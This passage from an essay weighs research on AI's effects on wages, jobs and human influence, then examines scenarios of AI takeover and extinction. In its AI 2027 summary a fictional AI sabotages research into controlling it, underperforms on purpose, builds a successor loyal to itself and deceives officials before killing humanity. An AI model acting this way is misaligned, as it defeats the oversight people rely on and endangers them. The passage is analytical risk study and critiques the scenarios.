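| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard tasks remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

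When wages "collapse", they fall to 0.5 units of output, not to zero, and stay there. From the starting values Korinek and Suh give, I calculate an initial wage of about 1.4 units, so workers lose almost two thirds of their pay and then get no rise while the economy grows by 18 per cent a year. Labour's share of income starts at 66 per cent and heads towards zero in the two AGI scenarios, because capital keeps growing and the number of workers does not.

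The most important assumption is whether there is a limit to how difficult the tasks humans can do are. If there is, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. If there are always enough harder tasks, wages can rise forever. Korinek and Suh note that the brain's finite computing capacity suggests a limit, but that a society might choose to keep some work human. In an extension of the model, enough of these "nostalgic jobs" keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

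Wages may also fall if automation goes too quickly, even if it is never complete, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a plainer account of the model. With the values from the simulations, the formulas put the limit surprisingly high. Faster automation raises long-run wage growth until machines are taking over about 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Beyond that, wages grow more slowly, and above 18 per cent a year they end up stuck at the low level. I wouldn't rely on these exact figures, since they depend on how much people save and how productive capital is.

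Two other extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, and give it a tenth of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. In the other extension, AI also automates research, so technology improves faster and raises the return on everything, including labour.

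### Restrepo: what is a person's hour worth?

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) starts where Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios end. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an economic advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, assumes that some finite amount of compute can replace a person in every kind of work, and that the total supply of compute grows without limit. He applies the first assumption even to therapy, arguing that enough compute would make up for any missing human touch. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise him for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes the consequences easier to argue about.

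Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. He suggests that bottleneck work might include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, while supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics. In the long run, machines take on all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the compute.

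He also explains why comparative advantage doesn't stop this. Suppose people did all the care and machines did everything else. The amount of care would stay fixed while everything else kept growing, so if care is a bottleneck, moving some machines into care would soon be profitable. Even in Ricardo's example, a large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price. The AI does the same in the earlier example when it provides care at 2 cents a unit.

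A person's hour is then worth the compute it saves, which for the carer above was one twenty-fifth of an AI hour. More compute always produces more output, so Restrepo expects its price to settle at a constant level above zero, and wages to settle with it. People doing supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost, since otherwise someone would automate the work.

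Labour's share of income still goes to zero, so people could earn a steady wage while almost all income went to the owners of compute. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$ operations per second, and that all the world's computers might one day perform $10^{54}$. Ten billion brains at the top of that range would together perform only $10^{28}$.

Restrepo's most reassuring result is that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. To prove this, he imagines some of them moving to a zone without AGI and producing what they used to produce. Since they could always do this, the wider economy must pay them at least as much to stay. The proof works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that if things like land and energy are also scarce, people in the zone would have to compete with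 the AGI economy for them. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, though workers who own no land may not benefit.

Much of Restrepo's apparent disagreement with Korinek and Suh comes from their different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines can already do 61 per cent of tasks at the start, which makes labour scarce and well paid. Their model also gives the same wage with full automation as with none. An office worker today would reasonably compare her future wage with her present one, and Restrepo finds that people's wages can drop sharply when an algorithm suddenly takes over the last of their tasks. If compute is the limit instead, he expects a smoother path, with total wages rising throughout.

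### What the 2026 job figures show

The best-known evidence of AI's effect on jobs so far comes from the American payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. The researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

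They found no general loss of jobs. Employment grew by about 6 per cent across the sample and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

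The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that AI may replace knowledge found in textbooks more easily than knowledge gained through experience.

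Critics have offered other explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026), which studied 243 million hires and 407 million job postings in four countries, argues that it is premature to blame AI because the jobs most exposed to it are often ones people can do from home. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming also favours remote work as the explanation, noting that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out.

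Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Young workers in the most exposed fifth had fallen 17.9 percentage points behind those in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for interest rates barely changed the gap (17.8 points). Adjusting for remote work, using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, reduced it to 15.2 points, and adjusting for education reduced it to 9.1. With all three adjustments together, the gap was 8.0 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero given the uncertainty in the estimate.

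I find the education result harder to dismiss than the interest-rate explanation, but it is difficult to interpret. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that degrees provide, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The remote-work and AI explanations may also be compatible. The newsletter post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into routine pieces that machines could then take over.

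The sample overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they say they don't know whether the trend will speed up, level off or reverse.

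Better data on the same period wouldn't settle the long-run question. In Korinek and Suh's example with plentiful capital, wages rise for most of the transition and then fall suddenly, so we would expect healthy employment figures both in that economy before the fall and in one where wages rise forever. A fall in junior hiring could be an early sign of collapse or a temporary adjustment. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many tasks remain that machines cannot do cheaply, but payroll records count jobs rather than tasks.

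### Would it be bad to lose work?

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work because he thinks it is bad for most people in ways they can't escape by changing jobs. He argues that employers have too much power over workers' lives, many jobs are insecure, and work takes over people's free time. He wants to speed up workplace automation, though he worries about machines taking over science, moral problems and everyday choices.

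The usual objection is that work also gives people meaning, and Restrepo ends his chapter on this point. He argues that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI hardly anyone would notice, so people would lose the sense that others need their work.

Danaher considers two answers. People could merge with technology to remain useful, or they could stop trying to be useful and devote themselves to games, crafts and other pursuits with goals they set themselves. He prefers the second, drawing on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Chess is a good example, since people still study it and compete at it although computers have beaten the best players for decades.

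Nick Bostrom takes the objection further in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem, so that leisure loses much of its point as well. You don't need to exercise if a pill keeps you fit, and you perhaps have less reason to bring up your own children if a robot would do it better. He answers that a life can still contain pleasure, rich experience, activities worth doing for their own sake and purposes people deliberately adopt. Some needs would also remain because they depend on who meets them, such as a friend's wish to have you at her wedding.

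I think these answers work better for some people than for others. Someone who packs boxes for the money might be much happier playing chess or seeing friends. A doctor who values her work because patients would die without it can't replace that with a game, even a challenging one. Danaher can fairly reply that few jobs are like hers.

Both books are mainly about whether people could live well without work once they have enough to live on. Today's pensioners live in a society that still needs workers, but people in Danaher's utopia would have to depend on an income that could be produced without their labour.

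## Could people lose influence without any AI takeover?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, and five co-authors argue that living on income from machines could be dangerous. They published the argument in January 2025 and presented a version at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as institutions stop depending on them, without AI systems coordinating to seize power. It could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

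The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls gradual disempowerment a "Phase 2" problem. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, in Phase 2 they still have to keep control of a society that can run without them. He adds that "gradual" is relative and the whole process might take only a few years.

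### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two things that keep institutions working in people's interests. One is explicit control, such as voting or switching to another business. The other is the leverage people have because institutions can't run without them. For example, a government can ignore a petition from railway workers more easily than a strike that leaves trains without drivers.

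Firms need people as workers and as customers, and customers influence what firms produce by what they buy. If wages collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, people might still have dividends or state payments to spend. But their spending could shrink as a share of the economy even while it grew. Suppose people now account for 60 of every 100 units of spending. If machines made the economy 100 times larger and people spent 10 times as much, they would spend 600 units out of 10,000. They would be much richer, but the share of production that responds to their choices would have fallen from 60 per cent to 6 per cent.

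David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that life could then be very comfortable for a long time. In his view, the frightening phase begins once the machine economy has doubled so many times that land, power or some other basic resource becomes scarce again. A family living on an acre of land might then look selfish, because the same resources could run millions of simulated minds that others consider more deserving.

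States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because educated, free citizens made them richer and stronger in war. He expects machines that can work and fight to remove this advantage. Governments also tolerate protest partly because most people have jobs and can't block roads all day, and they allow free movement partly because people have to get to work. Duvenaud thinks that if 30 or 40 per cent of people were free all day, a state that allowed today's forms of protest would collapse, so governments would restrict protest.

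Taxes are the easiest of these needs to measure. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models automation in the European Union, whose governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In the main scenario, where public services expand with demand, automation raises output by 12 per cent but still increases the deficit, because income moves from wages to more lightly taxed capital. If foreigners own the new machines, governments lose even more revenue. European states therefore depend on their workers at present. To manage without those workers, governments would have to spend a smaller share on services, charge fees, or raise more tax. The obvious people to tax are the owners of the machines, who would then gain political leverage.

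Culture has so far needed people to create it and pass it on. A custom that badly harms the people who practise it tends to die out, though sometimes slowly. If AI systems write most of the songs, stories and news, and increasingly exchange them with one another, ideas could spread widely without doing people any good.

Cultural changes could also keep people from noticing what they had lost. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) connects AI advice to older theories of power. The political scientist Robert Dahl held that one person has power over another to the extent that he can get her to do what she otherwise wouldn't. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep options off the table. Steven Lukes added the power to shape what people want, which is hard to detect because the people subject to it report no grievance.

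When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it faster in another, even if everyone makes defensible choices. Suppose a country automates most office work and its government comes to rely on taxes from three AI companies, so ministers hesitate to regulate them. The same companies supply the systems that summarise the news, and voters read that tighter rules would reduce the monthly payment they receive. They vote against the rules, the companies grow, and the government relies on them even more.

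### The argument in seven premises

1. Firms, governments and media serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. *(Empirical, about the past.)*
2. AI systems will be able to fill most of these roles better or more cheaply. *(Empirical, a forecast.)*
3. Competition will push institutions to use AI in these roles, even when the people in charge would rather not. *(Empirical, a forecast.)*
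4. An institution that no longer needs people will serve them less well, unless something else makes it do so. *(Empirical, with few precedents.)*
5. Votes, property and law will not be enough to make it do so, because their force also depends on people being useful. *(Empirical, a forecast.)*
6. Losses in the economy, the state and culture will reinforce one another until people cannot reverse them. *(Empirical, a forecast.)*
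7. A permanent loss of influence would be a catastrophe, even for people who lived comfortably. *(A value judgement.)*

The historical evidence for the first premise is mixed. Britain extended the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them, which fits Duvenaud's account well. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Pensioners don't easily fit the fourth premise, since they do little paid work and still receive some of the largest payments that rich states make. However, this has only happened in societies that still need workers.

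Wiblin pressed Duvenaud on the value judgement. If some things are good regardless of what people believe, machines might pursue them better than we would, and the machines' own preferences might count as well. Duvenaud answered that people who keep control can still choose such a future, whereas competition might produce one that nobody would endorse. This argument works for people who disagree about what is valuable, as long as they trust humanity to choose reasonably well.

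### Christiano, Kasirzadeh and the oil states

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, had described a slow loss of control in his 2019 post *What failure looks like*. In the first half of the post, the problem is measurement. It is easier to train a machine to reduce the number of reported crimes than to make people safer, and easier to make someone feel well informed than to inform her. As machines get better at achieving measurable goals, they increasingly shape society around those goals, and people gradually lose the ability to understand or correct what is happening. (In the second half, AI systems that seek influence for themselves cause a more sudden breakdown.)

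Christiano's slow failure could occur in a country where everyone had a job. It would be much less of a threat if people could specify what they really wanted. Kulveit and his co-authors worry about a case that better specification wouldn't fix, in which a company's AI understands its instructions perfectly but the company doesn't need the public.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls her version accumulative risk. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises her "Perfect Storm MISTER" scenario (manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement). In it, each harm is survivable, but together they weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Kulveit's scenario doesn't require a collapse, because people could have no say in how the trains or the economy are run even if the trains run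 on time and the economy grows quickly.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simpler pathway, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford to survive. This leaves out an important part of the hypothesis, because a government could prevent the poverty by paying everyone an income and still leave them without influence.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse* popularised a comparison between AI and oil revenue. A ruler who gets his money from oil has less reason to educate his people or listen to them than one who has to tax their work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison to argue that governments should tax AI use soon, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

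It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia is more relevant to the hypothesis as a real example of a population with material comfort and little political influence. The state provides its citizens with free health care and many government jobs, but they cannot vote it out of office.

Norway is the usual counterexample to the idea that large revenue from something other than work weakens democracy. It was an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and it still is one, which suggests that institutions can survive such revenue if they are strong before it arrives. Today's democracies would also be established before any AI revenue arrived. But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, fish and run the oil industry, so it doesn't show what happens when a state needs almost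 nobody's work.

### Owners, voters and courts

Wiblin asked Duvenaud why people's ownership of the machines wouldn't be strong protection, since the profits of an AI economy would flow to them. Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings likewise went from absolute power to a ceremonial role.

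The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a related argument in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. He accepts that humans might become rentiers who live well on the output of machines, and considers this close to the best outcome from a purely human point of view. But he denies that owning capital is enough to secure it. Owners who contribute nothing rely on others to manage their property and enforce their claim to it. If AI systems do all this work, an owner may be unable to judge how well they do it, let alone replace them.

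The aristocracy is a weaker precedent than it seems. Many noble families stayed rich for generations, and Duvenaud thinks they ended up only slightly poorer in absolute terms. They also lost ground to other people who had factories and ideas they lacked, whereas a modern investor can buy a fund that holds shares in nearly every listed company, including new ones once they go public. Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep a small rent forever. The case for losing influence is stronger, because a small rent is more likely to keep people comfortable than to give them control, and most people own too few shares to get much of either.

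Voters and courts would keep their formal powers too, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that formal authority can outlast effective influence. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise that humans will stay in charge and then find that they can't slow automation without falling behind other countries, so a new government would keep the same policy. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls the hope that today's democracies could check AI companies "simply delusional", because democratic oversight already does nothing to reverse the inequality that private economic power creates.

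That is an overstatement, since democracies have broken up monopolies and imposed steep taxes on the rich. The claim would also weaken the hypothesis. If governments already ignore most people while still needing them as workers and taxpayers, then being needed protects people less than the first premise supposes, and AI has less protection to remove.

### AI systems that work for ordinary people

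Earlier groups that lost power had no tireless expert adviser on their side. If AI is aligned with its users, each citizen could have one that reads a whole bill and tells her whether it would weaken her position. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Well-designed systems might even increase people's effective control. The post also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge.

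A first difficulty is coordination. A corporation can have a thousand AI systems that share information and pursue one goal. A thousand citizens with a system each have a thousand different goals, so they may find it hard to act together even if each system serves its user perfectly. Duvenaud expects this to get worse if everyone lives on state payments from a fixed budget, because each person's gain is then someone else's loss, and good advisers would help people fight each other for a share. (He admits that people could also cooperate to make the budget bigger.)

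The advice might also be correct but useless. An adviser could tell a small country that automating its army will weaken its citizens' influence over the state, and also that its neighbour is already automating. Good advice helps most when people are making mistakes, but much of the argument concerns situations where everyone understands the problem and acting alone is too risky. People sometimes solve such problems with treaties, which AI advisers might help negotiate and monitor.

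Whether people could fix problems as they emerge depends on how easy the problems are to notice. A slow change in what people want or consider normal is much easier to miss than a sharp fall in wages. Delegating decisions to AI would be safer if people set dates to take them back and check that they still can.

### People who fight back

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these scenarios leave out most of what sociologists know about change. His critique deals mainly with Kulveit and Kasirzadeh. He says both consider only feedback that increases the danger, and describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt.

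Jedlička describes several ways societies might push back. A public that sees AI as a threat to its livelihood may resist long before economists agree that it is one. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, facing a resistance movement of people it has displaced.

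He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party has more control over how companies deploy AI. Kulveit and his co-authors predict a global and permanent loss, so they would be wrong if people kept real influence in even one large region.

Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that, in the historical examples, the success of resistance depended heavily on whether the people resisting were needed. The machine-breakers of the 1810s lost, and Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct effect. The writers could pressure the studios because the studios couldn't make their shows without them. People whose employer has already replaced them have no such leverage when they strike. The scenarios also include some conflict. Jedlička notes that Kulveit's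 paper predicts an AI-enhanced security apparatus would contain any revolt, and Duvenaud's forecast of a crackdown assumes that many people would protest.

This answer leaves time for resistance to succeed. Workers have leverage until machines can replace them, and they could use it to win laws, ownership stakes or constitutional protections that outlast it. Jedlička's criticism therefore weakens the claim that people will lose power without resisting more than the claim that they would be weak once they had lost their leverage. His point about different countries is similarly limited, because a region that protected human roles would preserve people's influence only if it could also afford to defend itself against regions that didn't.

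### What 1.5 million conversations show

The largest relevant dataset concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper.

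They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In one of their examples, someone who values a forest asks an AI to write her public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment fails to express her view. Relying on AI isn't enough to make someone disempowered, since a person who can't navigate by the stars because she has GPS can still go where she wants.

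One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the ratings measure the *potential* for disempowerment. More than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since it treats a "mild" rating and a "moderate" one as agreeing.

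The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, such as confirming a user's belief that a network of agents was stalking him. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. If there were 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would involve severe potential for reality distortion.

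Rates varied by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent on society and culture and under 1 per cent on software development. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and often acted on them, and in 0.018 per cent they had taken actions that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message the AI wrote and regretting it. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't always report it in a later message.

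Sharma and colleagues then studied more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, especially from about June 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with this potential. The same was true of conversations in which they had apparently come to believe something false, but not of those in which they had acted against their values.

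These results provide little direct evidence about institutions. Well-informed people with excellent judgement could still lose influence if no institution needed them, and a badly misinformed workforce could keep its bargaining power as long as nobody could replace it. The study also looked only at single conversations, not at people working in institutions such as ministries or newsrooms.

The ratings are the most relevant finding because they suggest that the harm could spread through ordinary competition. If people like being told that they are right, a company that gives customers what they like may weaken their judgement without meaning to, and the customers won't complain. This fits Lukes's kind of power. But there is weaker evidence that choosing answers people like makes disempowering replies more common. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores an assistant's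 answers during training, on 360 prompts chosen to provoke such replies. Selecting answers by its scores barely changed how often they occurred.

Sharma and his co-authors suggest a link to Kulveit's argument. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams work faster but their output doesn't reflect their human members' values, they could win business, and important work would drift away from what people want. Researchers could test this fairly by comparing the decisions officials or journalists make with and without an AI assistant, then asking them later which decisions they still agree with.

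### Can governments lose the ability to take back control?

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a mechanism by which people could lose influence within government. AI systems that select which information gets attention make visible crises look more urgent than slow, serious problems. Governments move money and experts from prevention to emergencies, and gradually lose the people who could think about the long term. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so officials delegate more of it to AI. Once human ability falls below some threshold, rebuilding it costs more than any government will pay, and the values built into the AI systems stay fixed while people's values change.

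Sahoo's simulation reaches the point of no return in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures, and in 25 to 35 years with formal rights to contest decisions and guaranteed attention for important problems. These numbers come from a model, not government records, so they shouldn't count as forecasts. The model also assumes the feedback it is meant to explain, and it has no equivalent of the voters, unions and rival parties in Jedlička's account.

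Part of the mechanism is testable. If officials who delegate decisions to AI lose the ability to make them, agencies that hand a task to AI should become worse at doing it themselves than similar agencies that don't. Researchers could measure this by switching the AI off for a week each year and comparing how well both groups do the task. Sahoo's model also implies that prevention budgets would not recover after a crisis, which researchers could check.

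### Evidence that would count

Mass unemployment would support the second premise but would be little evidence for the others, because optimists who expect people to live well on AI dividends also expect them to stop working. Evidence of how people's influence changes after an institution stops needing them is more useful.

| What to observe | Would raise confidence in the hypothesis | Would lower it |
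|---|---|---|
| States that come to rely less on taxing wages | Elections become less free, or services for people without jobs deteriorate | Rights and services hold up for decades |
| Strikes in occupations where AI can do the work | Strikers stop winning concessions | They keep winning, through law or public support |
| Attempts to take a decision back from AI | Officials try and fail, or the cost rises each year | Officials do it routinely |
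| Countries that reserve roles for humans | They give up the rules under economic or military pressure | They keep the rules and remain rich and secure |
| Honest AI advisers in wide use | People get clear warnings and cannot act on them | People use the advice to organise and change policy |

Some of these observations could come early. A city could automate its planning office and then try to reverse a decision, or a union could strike at a firm that already has a working replacement for its members. Evidence about whole states will take much longer, and states that rely on AI revenue may differ from others in many ways besides their taxes. If the hypothesis is right, good evidence will arrive late, because people lose the ability to reverse a change some time before they need to use it. Small, deliberate tests of reversal are therefore more valuable than waiting for a national example.

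Duvenaud told Wiblin he thinks the most likely future is one in which people gradually lose some of their influence, then lose the rest through an alignment failure or a faster AI takeover.

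## Could AI systems replace humanity altogether?

AI systems that took over might keep people around, as Butler expected his machines to do. Anyone who predicts replacement therefore has to explain why humans would die out or give way to successors. Some writers think AI systems will seize power and remove anyone in the way. Others think AI systems will outcompete people without planning to. A few expect people to willingly hand the future over to AI, and would welcome it.

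### Takeover

The argument for a takeover that ends in extinction has five premises.

1. Companies build AI systems that outperform people at almost everything, including politics, research and engineering.
2. These systems have aims their makers did not intend, and nobody finds out in time to stop them.
3. They gain control of so many factories, weapons and institutions that people can no longer resist.
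4. They can keep themselves running without human workers.
5. People are in the way of what they want, and nothing in their aims gives them a reason to spare anyone.

If AI systems still needed human engineers to keep running, killing those engineers would also doom the systems. A system that cared even slightly about people might leave them some land and otherwise ignore them.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, all five premises come true. In the autumn of 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging research into how to control it. When testers add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some of this work, as though it had been deliberately doing the work badly. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

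Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies at 60 times human speed, doing the work of 18 million researchers. It designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials and gets its way mostly through ordinary lobbying. Kokotajlo and colleagues avoided giving it the power to talk anyone into anything, and think the plot would work even if it were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist. They describe December 2027 as probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

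In this story, people have already lost control when they lose their jobs in 2028. They are happy about losing their jobs because the government manages the change well and pays them generously. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace deal in which a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Officials believe it will serve both countries, but it serves the systems that designed it. By now leaders and managers only pretend to be in charge. Consensus-1 waits until it is very sure of winning, then kills people in mid-2030, when they are obstructing the spread of its factories and solar panels. Many of them live in luxury until shortly before then.

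The plot depends on several assumptions:

- OpenBrain can't tell whether Agent-4 is loyal, yet Agent-4 soon works out how to make Agent-5 loyal to itself.
- The committee votes to continue. If two members had changed their minds, the vote would have gone the other way.
- The American and Chinese systems make a deal with each other, and neither exposes the other's disloyalty.
- Robot factories multiply extremely fast. The robot economy doubles in less than a year, whereas today's economy takes about twenty.
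- People never get powerful AI systems that they can trust.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't claim much confidence in the details. They think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster, and they compare predicting such systems' strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They have also reconsidered OpenBrain's dominance. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of the year, and gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. With more rivals, more systems might expose a disloyal one, but each company has less time to stop and check its own system.

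Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that attackers in the story get much better technology while defenders' technology does not improve. He argues that a world close to building nanobots should also be able to detect outbreaks early and protect people on a large scale. Kokotajlo answered in a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the race ending nobody learns how to make AI systems loyal to anyone until it is too late, so the best defences would come from systems working for the other side. Eli Lifland, his co-author, thought it mattered more whether people could learn to check a system's loyalty by 2028. Buterin's objection is therefore much stronger if people have some capable systems they can trust than if they have none.

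*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 RAND report, examines how AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seemed more real to him than AI doom. He and his colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one by considering nuclear war, disease and deliberate damage to the climate. Killing everyone is far harder than killing a great many people, because humans are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet.

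ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports the conclusion that extinction caused by AI is possible but extremely difficult, and that disease is a greater threat than nuclear war or climate change. According to The Sociable, even to do considerable damage, an AI system would need someone to program it to do so, connect it to critical systems and let it make decisions. Vermeer recommends stronger safety measures but does not want to shut down AI research.

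RAND's starting hypothesis is useful to test because one convincing extinction scenario would refute it. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence, since a superintelligence might think of something the researchers did not. The researchers set out doubting that AI could cause human extinction, but found that it was possible.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues in reply to RAND that the hard part is gaining control. Past genocides show how easily a ruler can kill a population, and an AI system that had taken power permanently would face no time limit. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, the killing starts years after people's last chance to prevent it. RAND's finding is stronger evidence against a sudden attack on a working society than against this kind of slow takeover. But a system with nothing to fear from people would also have less reason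 to kill them, unless it wanted the land and energy they use.

### Competition

Many people doubt that AI systems would want power. They reason that humans seek dominance because evolution rewarded it, whereas engineers design AI systems and don't need to include such a drive. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found five speakers making this argument a total of six times in the podcast interviews they analyzed for *Why They Disagree*. But Dan Hendrycks (2023) of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution is shaping AI systems too.

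Hendrycks's argument has four premises: AI agents meet the conditions for natural selection; competition favours traits that help agents spread at people's expense; people can't remove these traits as fast as competition rewards them; and agents with these traits will eventually take what people need to live. The argument doesn't require anyone to plan a takeover or any single system to dominate. Hendrycks expects the agents' character to change, whereas Kulveit and his co-authors allow for AI that remains perfectly obedient.

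The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, each generation must resemble the previous one, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems easily meet all three. Companies adapt them to different tasks, developers build new models from the data and methods of old ones, and successful models attract more users and imitators. But car designs, languages and musical genres also meet the conditions, and Hendrycks lists all three as examples. He answers that AI agents, unlike many of the examples on his list, could act for themselves and exist without people.

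Meeting the conditions also doesn't show how strong the selection is. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematical basis of his argument, helps to separate the two questions:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

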